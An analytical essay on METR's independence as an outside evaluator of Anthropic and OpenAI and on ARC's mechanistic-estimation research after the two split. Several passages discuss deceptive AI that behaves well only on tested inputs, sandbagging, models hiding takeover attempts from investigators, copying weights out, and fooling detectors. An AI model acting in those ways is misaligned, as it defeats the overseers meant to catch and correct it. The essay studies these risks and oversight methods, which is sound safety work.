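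Gyges also traces some of METR's donations back to people with a stake in Anthropic. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, gets most of its money from investors in the company. It funded a program at RAND that gave METR $10 million, about a seventh of what METR raised in 2026 if the grant is part of that total. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits to having no proof. METR's rule on donations would not have stopped the grant, because the rule as METR states it covers the companies' employees and not their investors. However, the influence would be very indirect, and METR has enough other donors that it probably doesn't depend on any one of them.

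### Access that a company can withdraw

Since 2023 METR has published 15 reports on the abilities of particular models, and it worked with the developers on 12 of them. The other three covered Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen, which anyone could download, so METR did not need permission to test them.

METR can't study a company's internal use of AI this way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face incident, because those problems arose much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its agents and responds when one misbehaves, and outsiders can't learn this from the model alone. Apollo, another evaluation group, has an interest in the matter because it hopes to work inside the companies, but METR had reached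 much the same view in January 2025.

METR needs an invitation from the companies to do its most important work. Before the Frontier Risk Report, it had to negotiate an agreement with them, with advice from the law firm Neal & Leroy (2026). Such an agreement can protect METR's right to publish its findings, but it can't require a company to take part in the next assessment.

METR also has to convince companies that their secrets are safe with it, because a serious leak could lose it the trust of several companies at once. METR (2026) explains that it sorts information into six levels, and that it keeps material at the strictest level from most of its own staff. Attackers stole a key for using public models in March 2026, and in May they probed METR's systems and tried to reach internal data. METR (2026) believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but it called both incidents near-misses and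 spent more on security afterwards.

A company that gives METR access also supplies much of the evidence for its assessment. For its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data. The estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled came mainly from Anthropic's own version of a public capability index, which showed 1.9 times the earlier rate. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR was free to question the company's numbers and did so, but it had no comparable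 source of its own.

### Who decides what METR can publish

METR's rights have improved a great deal since the team tested GPT-4 and Claude. After those tests, Barnes had to explain that the team had not audited either model.

| Work | The company's control over publication | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of GPT-4 and Claude, 2023 | Nondisclosure agreements gave the team no right to report its findings | ARC and OpenAI published short accounts |
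| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Each company approved the non-public evidence about itself but had no editorial control | METR noted any redactions that mattered to its conclusions |
| Review of Anthropic's August 2026 report on misalignment | Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it | Anthropic redacted nothing |
| Assessment of AI research at Anthropic, October 2026 | Anthropic could redact non-public information but could not veto the conclusions | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

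The last two rows seem surprising, since Anthropic removed nothing when it had a veto and a great deal after giving it up. The likely reason is the difference in how much METR had seen. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, called their work relatively lightweight and based it only on the company's internal version of the report. They made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but did not change their conclusions. The October team had seen confidential data on how Anthropic develops its models, and Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. Better access may therefore make METR's conclusions sounder but harder for readers to check.

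METR had secured the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted information. Its right to disclose redactions prevented Anthropic from making METR's case look complete when it was not.

The October assessment still falls short of what Ajeya Cotra of METR had asked for a few weeks earlier. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) wrote in her own name that outsiders will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but should not have to trust their scientific judgment. If evaluators publish their evidence and methods, she argued, other scientists can tell which evaluators are competent, and companies will find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. She accepted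 that some redactions were unavoidable. By her standard, the assessment is much harder to judge than METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, which she thought gave a careful reader almost as good a basis for an opinion as she had.

### Personal and institutional ties

METR's conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing any that remain in the relevant assessment. Refusing company money is one way METR reduces them. Friendships are harder to remove, and METR has disclosed, in a report that Gyges quotes, that "some METR staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies." In the same report, METR said it worked alongside some of those companies' staff at Constellation, a shared workspace where Barnes's team had also worked in 2022.

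Two people who helped the team at ARC also had links to Anthropic at the time. Holden Karnofsky, who advised the team and sat on ARC's board until April 2023, is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. He now works at Anthropic and led the work on version 3.0 of its scaling policy, which provides for the risk reports that METR sometimes reviews. Paul Christiano, who supervised Barnes, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which chooses some of the company's directors and whose members have no financial stake in Anthropic. He was a trustee when the evaluators announced they were leaving ARC, and he stepped down in April 2024.

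Christiano's closest link is now to OpenAI. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation and its Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how the company manages risk. He is also married to a METR staff member. METR assesses OpenAI's models and investigates its incidents, so its findings can reflect well or badly on a committee that includes a staff member's husband. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that his decision was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices. He did not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level, and he wanted the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results."

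The split from ARC happened to reduce a later conflict of interest. Christiano has since returned to ARC, so if the evaluators had stayed, one of the leading figures in their own organization would now be helping to oversee OpenAI, a company they assess. METR can handle the remaining conflict more easily, for instance by keeping one person off its work on OpenAI. Since Christiano joined the board, METR has published a study of weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its agents, so the tie has not kept it from criticizing the company.

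### Amodei's embedded evaluators

These ties attracted wider attention in September 2026, when Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed giving METR a much larger role. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. His main reasons were that AI was speeding up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face incident suggested to him that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage.

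In the first step of Amodei's plan, each frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators, "such as METR," ongoing access much like an employee's. The evaluators would verify that the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. In later steps, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits, and governments would seek agreement with authoritarian states. Companies are unlikely to slow down if they can't tell whether their competitors are doing the same, so the plan depends on someone being able to check. Amodei compared the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. He committed Anthropic to the first step immediately and called on governments to require it of other companies.

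On October 15 Anthropic announced that a METR team had started work on these terms. Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment and desks in its offices, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, stressed that the company could not veto their conclusions. Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is that an independent evaluator should hold no shares in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the financial requirements fairly comfortably, but its operational independence is more doubtful because it could not do this work without Anthropic's computers, data and consent.

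### "Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?"

Gyges answered "No" to the question four days after *Fortune* reported Amodei's proposal. The most serious objection concerns personal ties. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw from the audit, and that METR should hire an accounting firm to review its conflicts publicly. METR's disclosure supports part of this objection by establishing that strong social ties exist, but it does not establish how many of the people assessing Anthropic have them or how close they are.

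Gyges also thinks METR is far too small. It has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Six people can investigate a few questions chosen in advance, as they did in October, but they can't monitor everything the company does. Amodei had described something closer to that full monitoring. EconoTimes cites Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face as saying that access is of limited use without expertise and tests that others can repeat.

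Gyges is most persuasive in the comparison with banking. Bank supervisors work for the government, and their instructions to banks have legal force. METR's staff also work inside the company they assess, but they have no such power, and Anthropic can ask them to leave. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access was permanent, but that depends entirely on Anthropic keeping its promise, and in February the company had dropped an earlier promise to pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raised the same problem with the whole plan. He agreed with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should police itself, especially if led by a company that was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell its shares.

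Gyges goes further and says the proposal may be an attempt to sabotage oversight. This is less likely given that Anthropic had asked Congress in June to require independent testing and to let the government block dangerous releases (Quartz, 2026). A company trying to avoid real regulation might still ask for such rules if it expected Congress to do nothing, but Gyges offers no evidence that Anthropic expected this.

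METR's published work is the best evidence against the prediction that it will "play nice" to keep its access. In May 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risks from automated AI research and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion (METR 2026). METR criticized the analysis and the small staff survey that Anthropic had partly relied on. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. None of these findings would have forced Anthropic to stop anything, so they don't show how either side would behave if a great deal of money were at stake.

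### What would take more than a separate organization

If METR concluded that a new model was too dangerous for Anthropic to use even internally, and Anthropic disagreed, the October terms would let METR publish its conclusion and reveal that the company had redacted the evidence. Anthropic could still keep using the model and decline to renew the arrangement. METR's legal separation would only prevent anyone at Anthropic from dismissing METR's managers or rewriting its report.

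METR could deal with some of the objections. It could extend its rule on donations to cover large investors, pay for its tokens, keep people with close ties to a company from working on its assessments, and let an outsider review its conflicts. It could do little about its dependence on invitations. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter signed by more than 100 researchers and others, asked companies to admit several evaluation groups, limit redactions in time and scope, and refrain from retaliating over unflattering findings. It also called for evaluators to have funding that would survive such findings. Charles Foster of METR signed in a personal capacity.

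The October redactions might well satisfy the letter, which allows a company to protect critical intellectual property. As a partial remedy in such cases, the letter says evaluators should be able to speak promptly and without filtering to a company's board and other oversight bodies, which could presumably see the evidence that the public can't. At OpenAI, one of those bodies is the committee on which Christiano sits. Such access would give METR's findings more weight there, but it would also make METR's conflict of interest more awkward.

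All of this would still depend on the companies' agreement. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedding evaluators may achieve little if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. A law could require companies to admit evaluators and let a regulator act on their findings. It would also have to specify who chooses the evaluators, because a company that could pick its own could replace METR with a more lenient one. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's June proposal addresses this with a system that rates evaluators and assigns them to companies. It would also require evaluators to have no financial ties to the company, which could raise the question of METR's free tokens again.

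Even an evaluator with legal powers would need a standard to enforce. Cotra argues that companies' safety claims are still too vague to verify, and that nobody has settled how to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control. She therefore wants investigators to produce evidence first, so that companies, scientists and governments can agree on standards later. A bank supervisor can check a bank's capital against a number set in a rule, but METR's team at Anthropic has no such number for the risk of losing control of AI, so it would have to rely largely on its own judgment whatever powers it had.

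In September, companies pledged in a White House accord to work with outside auditors or evaluators. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among the principles he proposed for legislation. Both the accord and Anthropic's arrangement with METR are voluntary.

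## ARC's theoretical bet after the split, 2024 to 2026

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, left in April 2024 to join the US AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. This was about a month before ARC's legal separation from METR was complete. Jacob Hilton led ARC until August 2026, when Christiano returned as executive director and Hilton stayed on as vice president of research.

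Christiano had never left ARC entirely, as he sat on its board and was a senior author of its main 2026 paper. He wrote in *Returning to ARC* (2026) that he still spends one day a week at the institute's successor, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September he also joined the OpenAI Foundation's board.

The team is small. *Heuristic explanations*, an entry in an outside survey of AI safety research, estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work full time on ARC's kind of research. ARC's latest research note, from December 4, 2026, has nine authors, some of whom may be visitors. ARC looks mainly for people trained in mathematics, physics or computer science, and says most of its team first came as visiting researchers, typically for ten weeks. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), an account of a visit in December 2025, says ARC had a reputation for being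 "unusually theoretical and abstract." Christiano expects the team to grow quickly. On his return he advertised for a chief of staff and for an "automation lead," who would hand over as much of the research as possible to AI.

### From the diamond to prime numbers

ARC's researchers came to think that solving ELK first required an explanation of why a model makes its predictions. Suppose that in training the vault's model predicts a diamond on the screen because there is one in the room. If it later predicts a diamond for some other reason, such as a tampered camera, the old explanation no longer accounts for the output, and a detector could flag it. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection. Filan (2023) discussed it with Mark Xu, an ARC theorist, as a possible way to catch a model that behaves well until it has a chance to turn against people.

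The detector needs an explanation that a computer can use, and nobody expects a full mathematical proof for a large network. ARC therefore studied heuristic arguments, which reach a best guess by presuming that quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Prime numbers are an example. A number near one million is prime if no prime up to 1,000 divides it. Half of all numbers are not divisible by 2, two-thirds are not divisible by 3, four-fifths are not divisible by 5, and so on. If these events were independent, you could multiply the fractions for all the primes up to 1,000 and conclude that about 8.1% of numbers near one million are prime. The events are not quite independent, so this estimate is a little too high. A better argument, the prime number theorem, gives 1/ln(1,000,000), or about 7.2%.

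You could also pick 100 integers near one million at random and count the primes. The typical error is √(0.072 × 0.928 / 100), or about 2.6 percentage points, so a count of 5 or 10 would be unremarkable. Reducing the error to a tenth of a point would require testing about 67,000 integers, while the theorem gives a better answer without testing any.

ARC calls a prediction like the theorem's a mechanistic estimate, because it comes from the structure of the problem. In ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), Eric Neyman gives an extreme example of how strictly the researchers apply this idea. A program takes *n* bits as input, and a simple argument suggests that its average output is 0. It then outputs 1 on each of 100 tested inputs. Sampling would give an estimate of 1, but a mechanistic estimate should be 100/2^*n*, which is almost zero if *n* is large, because the method gives no reason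 to assume that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones.

This looks perverse, and if the program always outputs 1, the estimate stays badly wrong until somebody supplies the reason it does so. But a deceptive AI system might behave well on every input its developers try and badly on others. Anyone who assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones would miss the bad behavior.

ARC's approach depends on its "no-coincidence principle", which holds that whenever a program does something that would be very unlikely according to a simple heuristic argument, some structure in the program explains it. Outside academics have taken up a formal version of this idea, including Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), who proposed a class of random networks on which to study it in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*.

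ARC also tried to estimate the probability of very rare neural network outputs. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton reported that methods using the network's internals beat plain sampling. The best results, however, came from choosing inputs that made the rare output more likely and correcting for that choice. The team then turned to simpler networks and a more definite goal.

### The matching sampling principle

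Until 2025, ARC had no standard for judging whether a mechanistic estimate was good enough. It then decided to compare its estimates with those from sampling with the same amount of computation, and conjectured that a mechanistic method can always do at least as well. It calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

Let *M* be a type of program, such as a neural network of a given shape, with parameters *θ*. It takes a context *c* and an input *x*, both random strings of bits, and outputs a number. The principle states that for every *M* there is an estimator *G*, and for every *θ* there is an explanation *π*, no longer than a constant multiple of *θ*, such that for every tolerance *ε* > 0:

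1. *G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) takes at most a constant multiple of the time needed to run the program 1/*ε*² times.
2. E_*c*[(*G*(*θ*, *π*, *c*, *ε*) − E_*x*[*M*_*θ*(*c*, *x*)])²] ≤ *ε*² × E_*c*[Var_*x*(*M*_*θ*(*c*, *x*))].
3. *G* is mechanistic.

The left side of the inequality is the estimator's squared error, averaged over contexts. The right side is the squared error you would expect from running the program on 1/*ε*² random inputs. If *ε* is 0.1, there are 100 runs, and in the prime example the estimator would have to come within about 2.6 percentage points of the true value.

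The random context is there to stop the estimator from copying the right answer out of the explanation. It allows far too many possible questions for a short explanation to list the answers, so the explanation has to contain something more general about the program.

The third condition has no formal definition, but Mike Winer of ARC gives the working rule that an estimator must never assume unobserved behavior resembles observed behavior. The rule applies to every part of the network as well as to the whole. An estimator may still examine randomly chosen inputs, as long as it doesn't generalize from them.

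The principle is bold. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) point out that it would let someone estimate how often one chess-playing network beats another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play. ARC's evidence is mainly philosophical argument, cases where the principle seems to hold, and the lack of a convincing counterexample.

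An explanation is useless if nobody can find it, so ARC has a second version of the principle, called "train and explain." It says that for every training algorithm there should be an explaining algorithm that takes at most a constant multiple of the training time. The explaining algorithm follows the training and records each piece of structure as it appears. If explaining a model took as long as training it, the cost would double, which Neyman considers a small price for avoiding catastrophe.

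There is a good reason to study a network's training as well as the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that any program can be scrambled so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing beyond what the program does. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, no analysis of them could succeed, but an observer who had watched the structure form during training might still have the information the estimator needs.

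### How an estimate could help with alignment

Neyman starts from a simple plan for making a model safe. Developers build a "catastrophe detector," perhaps from a group of AI systems that investigate whether an output is dangerous. They then search for the kinds of inputs most likely to lead the model to trigger the detector, and train the model to be less likely to trigger it.

If catastrophes are rare, the developers can't tell whether the training is working. Suppose the detector raises an alarm only when three independent conditions hold together, and each holds for one input in a million. The chance of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸, and estimating it by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew the conditions were independent could estimate each separately, with about three million runs in total, and multiply the results.

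A good mechanistic estimate would let developers train against a disaster that had never happened in any test, which ordinary training can't do because it can't penalize behavior that never appears. Christiano explained in the comments on his August post that a deceptive model can behave just like an honest one in training, but that it would be caught if training could account for what its reasoning would lead to in other situations.

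People would use the estimator to get a number, without having to understand the explanation, which might be as large and unreadable as the network. Christiano gave the example of a chess program that deliberately plays badly in certain games. The estimator would give a lower chance of winning in those games, without showing that the program wasn't trying. Developers could similarly use it to estimate how likely an investigation would be to find something horribly wrong with an AI system's actions. That probability should jump when the system begins an attempt to take over, unless the system could also hide the attempt from the investigation.

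The estimate can be no more reliable than the detector, and a model smarter than the detector could fool it. This problem is closely related to the one ARC began with in 2021. Mechanistic anomaly detection was meant to help, but Winer wrote in June 2026 that nobody had managed to turn it into a well-defined conjecture and that it had mostly been set aside.

### Random networks

ARC's first successes under the new standard were on mathematical puzzles, such as estimating how often a random assignment satisfies a randomly generated logical formula. Its main result so far, which Wu and colleagues published in May 2026, concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), among the simplest neural networks. Each layer multiplies its inputs by a grid of weights and then applies a simple function, in most experiments the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The weights were random, as they are before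 training starts, and the task was to predict the network's average output over random inputs.

Calculating a single neuron's average output takes no sampling. If the number entering a ReLU follows the standard bell curve, the average output is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Later layers are harder because the numbers entering them no longer follow a perfect bell curve and are no longer independent of each other. ARC's method tracks statistics called cumulants. First-order cumulants are the neurons' averages, second-order ones measure how their values vary and move together, and higher orders describe departures from the bell curve. The algorithm starts with the known cumulants of the inputs, approximates how each layer changes them, and ends with an estimate of the network's average output. Tracking higher orders makes the estimate more accurate in wide networks but takes more computation.

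Wu and colleagues proved that, when high precision is required, the best version of the method needs less computation than sampling to reach the same accuracy, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks of fixed depth that apply a polynomial function after each layer. They then tested the method on ReLU networks 256 neurons wide, running the networks on about 17 billion inputs to find the true averages.

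The advantage was large in shallow networks and shrank quickly with depth. The last row of this table comes from *A technique census of Phase 1* (2026), which a participant in ARC's later contest wrote with AI's help.

| Hidden layers, at width 256 | ARC's method compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse, when it tracked cumulants up to the fourth order |
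| 32 | 1.3 times better and unstable, when it tracked them up to the third |

The method did especially well on rare events, which matter most for safety. If an event happens once in 570,000 runs, a sample of about 5,700 runs will almost certainly not include it, so sampling is useless for estimating its probability. With about the same amount of computation, ARC's method estimated such probabilities with a typical error of less than 30%.

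Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a tiny network to imitate another. This worked, though slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. They measured computation by counting arithmetic operations, but in running time their method was often slower than sampling because they had not tried to optimize the code.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In late spring 2026 ARC invited the public to beat its method in a contest run by the company AIcrowd. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* promised at least $100,000 in prizes. Each entry was a program that received the weights of a random network and had to predict the average activity of the network's neurons within a fixed limit on arithmetic operations. Contestants could use any method, including sampling, and could have AI write their code. ARC expected the best possible methods to be mechanistic.

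But in Phase 1, which opened on June 18 and used networks with 32 hidden layers, the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling," according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. In *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, contestant skye_nygaard (2026) reported a score 4.2 times better than the sampling benchmark for an entry that replaced random inputs with a fixed set of evenly spread ones. The entry still ran the network on some inputs and generalized to the rest, so it was not mechanistic by Winer's rule.

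This shows that ARC's best-known method fails in deep networks, as ARC had warned, and that many contestants working over a summer published no replacement. The teams at the very top of the leaderboard had not explained their methods by mid-August, so one of them may have found something better. The result doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which only requires that a good mechanistic method exist.

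For Phase 2, which closed on October 17, the organizers made the networks four times as wide and half as deep so that methods like ARC's would be more competitive. A win for a mechanistic method in that round would be encouraging, but it would leave the problem of depth largely unsolved.

### A stronger conjecture fails

ARC had also hoped to prove the stronger claim that a mechanistic estimator can always beat sampling by at least a small margin. Sampling's squared error after *N* runs is proportional to 1/*N*, so the sum of these errors over *N* = 1, 2, 3 and so on grows without limit. ARC conjectured that for every problem, there is a mechanistic estimator whose squared errors have a finite sum, which means they must shrink slightly faster than 1/*N*.

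This condition appealed to ARC because it is purely formal. ARC can't define "mechanistic" precisely, so it can't tell an AI system to search for mechanistic estimators. It could instead tell one to search for estimators with a finite total, and hope that these would be mechanistic.

The conjecture is very likely false. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, December 4, 2026) reported that an unreleased OpenAI model, used in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, had found a counterexample to a closely related version. ARC checked the counterexample with the proof checker Lean. ARC had been about to publish six months of work on the conjecture, including several problems for which such estimators do exist.

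Hilton and colleagues regard this as a minor setback for the matching sampling principle, which requires an estimator only to match sampling, not to beat it. This is logically reasonable, since the counterexample doesn't contradict the weaker claim. But ARC has lost its most promising substitute for a definition of "mechanistic," and the principle will be hard to test conclusively without one. The substitute was flawed anyway, because some refined forms of sampling also satisfy it.

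ARC called the roughly one person-year it spent on the work "a strategic mistake, even ex ante," mainly because it could have predicted that AI would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. It is now putting more effort into concepts, writing and preparation for more capable AI. Its researchers once needed little more than pen and paper, but access to a company's unreleased models would now be useful to them.

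### How far this is from a frontier model

The four-layer networks in ARC's paper have about 330,000 weights, while Christiano says a frontier model has trillions. Training is probably a bigger problem than size, because ARC's method gets better as networks get wider. In a random network, the low-order cumulants capture most of what matters, but training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the algorithm would have to identify which ones to track.

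ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares the plan to a proof by induction. Every network starts out random, so random networks are the base case. The inductive step would update the explanation each time training adjusts the weights. ARC has ideas for this step but no working method. In 2025 it made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer, where training changed only the final layer of weights.

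Christiano acknowledged in August that ARC could not yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He said it would be "a huge milestone" to explain those in AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks that ARC uses as test cases. Winer wrote that ARC did not fully understand any non-trivial problem that required finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure would be "a huge red flag."

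Real data is another difficulty, because ARC's theorems assume that inputs follow a known mathematical distribution, and nobody has a formula for what people type into a chatbot. ARC would let an estimator learn about the outside world from samples, since the outside world has not been through training that could make it deceptive, and would require mechanistic analysis only for the model. Winer wrote that ARC had spent very little time on this. He thought the most neglected part of the agenda was the question of what to align a model to once the tools exist.

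### Christiano's odds

Christiano describes ARC as a backup plan. He thinks there is a 20% to 30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. If they do, people might have months or a few years to find an alternative during a crisis, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance.

Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that everything a program does has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the behavior in the first place. Mathematicians have discovered thousands of surprising patterns by hand and usually managed to explain them by hand. Christiano hopes that if training can discover a complicated behavior, a similar automatic process can discover the explanation. He gives this less than an even chance.

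He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labor obsolete. Those goals are to automatically and efficiently find explanations of models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about the models' behavior that can't be answered by sampling. If ARC succeeds, he expects the risk of an AI takeover to fall a lot. Allowing for the likelihood of failure, he estimates that ARC's work over the next few years will cut the risk by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

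These figures are Christiano's own judgment, and he has an obvious interest in the project. Still, few research leaders publish a 90% chance of missing their main goals, and he is now asking people to join the project despite that estimate. In 2021 he gave about even odds of solving ELK in the worst case, but the goals have changed too much since then to measure any loss of confidence.

He also thinks that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months (between February and August 2027). ARC's progress is easier to check than it was in 2021, because a contestant's program can now beat its algorithm and a computer can check a counterexample. But these tests apply to particular methods and conjectures. ARC could always defend its main principle by saying that the right estimator exists and nobody has found it yet, so the deadline will be a useful test only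 if ARC decides in advance what would count as failure.

### Objections and replies

The most fundamental objection in the comments on Christiano's post came from a commenter who argued that alignment is not a fact about a model's computation. Whether an assistant has served its user well depends on what the user wanted, what the user was mistaken about, who else was affected and how things turned out. The commenter argued that even a complete account of the network would not show which differences between computations matter. Someone outside the network has to decide that, and deciding may be the hard part of alignment.

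In reply to a related question, Christiano said that ARC works only on questions with a precise meaning for now and will then move to things people can observe. The hard case is something people care about but can't observe directly, such as whether the diamond is really there. He would like to define it as whatever causes the regularities people observe, but called this "far from a complete story." The objection therefore still applies to the agenda as a whole. It is much weaker against narrower uses, such as estimating how often a model would copy its weights to an outside server, where people can agree on what to count.

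Another reader asked why a model that learns to exploit its training would not also learn to exploit the mechanistic estimate. Christiano answered that the estimate would depend on how the model thinks, not only on how it behaves in training, and that ARC would test any proposed algorithm against a model that wanted a good score only as a means of taking over. His answer assumes the estimate is accurate for models under pressure to defeat it, but ARC has shown good accuracy only for random networks, which are under no such pressure.

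A blunter critic called the plan a bet on P = NP, the conjecture that every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP. He seems right, because ARC needs to explain only the networks that training produces, and the explaining algorithm can observe the training. But the critic did identify the step that Christiano himself thinks is more likely than not to fail.

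Christiano himself raised one of the strongest arguments against the project. He thinks existing methods could probably be developed enough to align superhuman AI, but that a takeover might still happen because companies applied them badly. In that case, talented researchers would do more good by improving those methods than by joining ARC. He thinks most of the field should work on improving them, and defends ARC only as a small effort to pursue a different kind of idea.

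### Whether losing the evaluators mattered

ARC's theoretical work went better after the split than before it. In November 2025, Neyman wrote that ARC was making progress at the fastest pace he had seen since his internship there in 2022, a period that includes the evaluation team's entire time at ARC. But he attributed most of the progress to the new goal of competing with sampling, which ARC adopted only in 2025, and not to the departure of the evaluation team, which had always worked separately.

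If the split helped ARC by freeing Christiano's time, ARC saw little of that benefit at first, because he left for the government before the separation was complete. Most of the results since then have come under Hilton's leadership. Funding for theory doubled in 2024, but donors might have given as much if the evaluators had stayed.

It is also hard to find a clear case where the split harmed ARC. ARC now wants an engineer to build tools, arrange access to models and computing power, and automate its research. Some of the evaluators had some of these skills and might have helped. But ARC obtained an unreleased model from OpenAI without them, and AIcrowd ran its contest. The person-year lost to the false conjecture is a more plausible case of harm. METR's staff measure how fast AI is improving, and if they had still been colleagues, they might have warned the theorists earlier that a model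 would soon be able to settle the question. But ARC calls this predictable in hindsight, so it may have lacked the will to change course more than it lacked the information.

None of this shows what ARC would have achieved if its evaluators had stayed. ARC's remaining team is so small that one good idea or one new hire could explain the difference in progress between two years, and AI also became far more useful for mathematics over the same period.

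## Should theory and applied testing share an organization?

ARC's theorists and evaluators shared a director, board and payroll for about two years, but they did hardly any research together. ARC Evals was nearly a separate organization from the start, so its departure is a weak test of whether theory and testing belong in one organization. It can still show which general arguments fit the facts. Most of those arguments start from the differences between theory and testing.

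| | Theory at ARC | Testing at ARC Evals and METR |
|---|---|---|
| Time to a result | Years for the main goal, months for a partial result | A week or two to measure a model, months to assess a company |
| Sign of failure | A counterexample, or a long stretch without progress | A model does something the tests suggested it couldn't |
| Audience | Alignment researchers and mathematicians, and AI developers if a method ever works | AI companies, governments and the public |
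| Secrecy | Low, with public prizes and open problems | High, with unreleased models and company data |
| Staff | People with training in mathematics, physics or computer science | Engineers, machine-learning researchers and many contractors |
| Direct spending in 2023 | $0.9 million | $4.2 million |
| Dependence on AI companies | Slight until 2026, when ARC used an unreleased OpenAI model | Heavy for the most important work |

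The contrast has softened since METR began studying agents' inclinations, which it can't measure quickly, and ARC ran a contest with a public leaderboard.

### The pull of quick results

The best-known argument for separation draws on *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning* (March, 1991), which divides what organizations do into exploration, the search for new possibilities, and exploitation, the use and refinement of what they already know. The two compete for money and attention, and exploration tends to lose because its returns are less certain and take longer to arrive. March gave the example of basic research and product development. An organization that does both soon finds out whether its products work, so it gets better at making them, earns more from them and makes more of them. Without anyone deciding against exploration, it may eventually become so skilled at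 a second-rate activity that it neglects a better one it has never practiced.

ARC's budget changed much as March would have predicted. By 2023 evaluations took up most of it, only a year after they had begun.

But there is little sign that the theorists lost money or staff. Their team grew that year, and ARC could hardly have used grants earmarked for the evaluators to fund theory. Theory spending doubled in 2024, which might mean the evaluators had been holding it back, or might partly reflect a full year's pay for people ARC had hired partway through 2023.

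The theory and testing teams competed for Christiano's time, and the split didn't end that competition. In April 2024, just as the testing team was moving out, ARC lost its leading theorist when he left to work on testing for the government.

March had pointed out that the same trade-off occurs at the level of a person, an organization and a whole society. Splitting an organization moves the choice to another level without removing it. Donors and job applicants now choose between METR and ARC, and METR has attracted far more money and staff. Quick results can crowd out theory across a field even if the theorists have their own organization.

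March also ran a simulation that bears on how much contact two such teams should have. In the simulation, 50 people hold beliefs about 30 facts, and their organization has an official set of beliefs, which March called its code. In each round, people adopt some of the code's beliefs, and the code shifts toward the beliefs of people whose views are more accurate than the code. Beliefs ended up most accurate when people adopted the code slowly but the code shifted quickly toward the views of the better-informed people. If everyone conforms quickly, they agree before they have found out much, and nobody disputes their shared mistakes.

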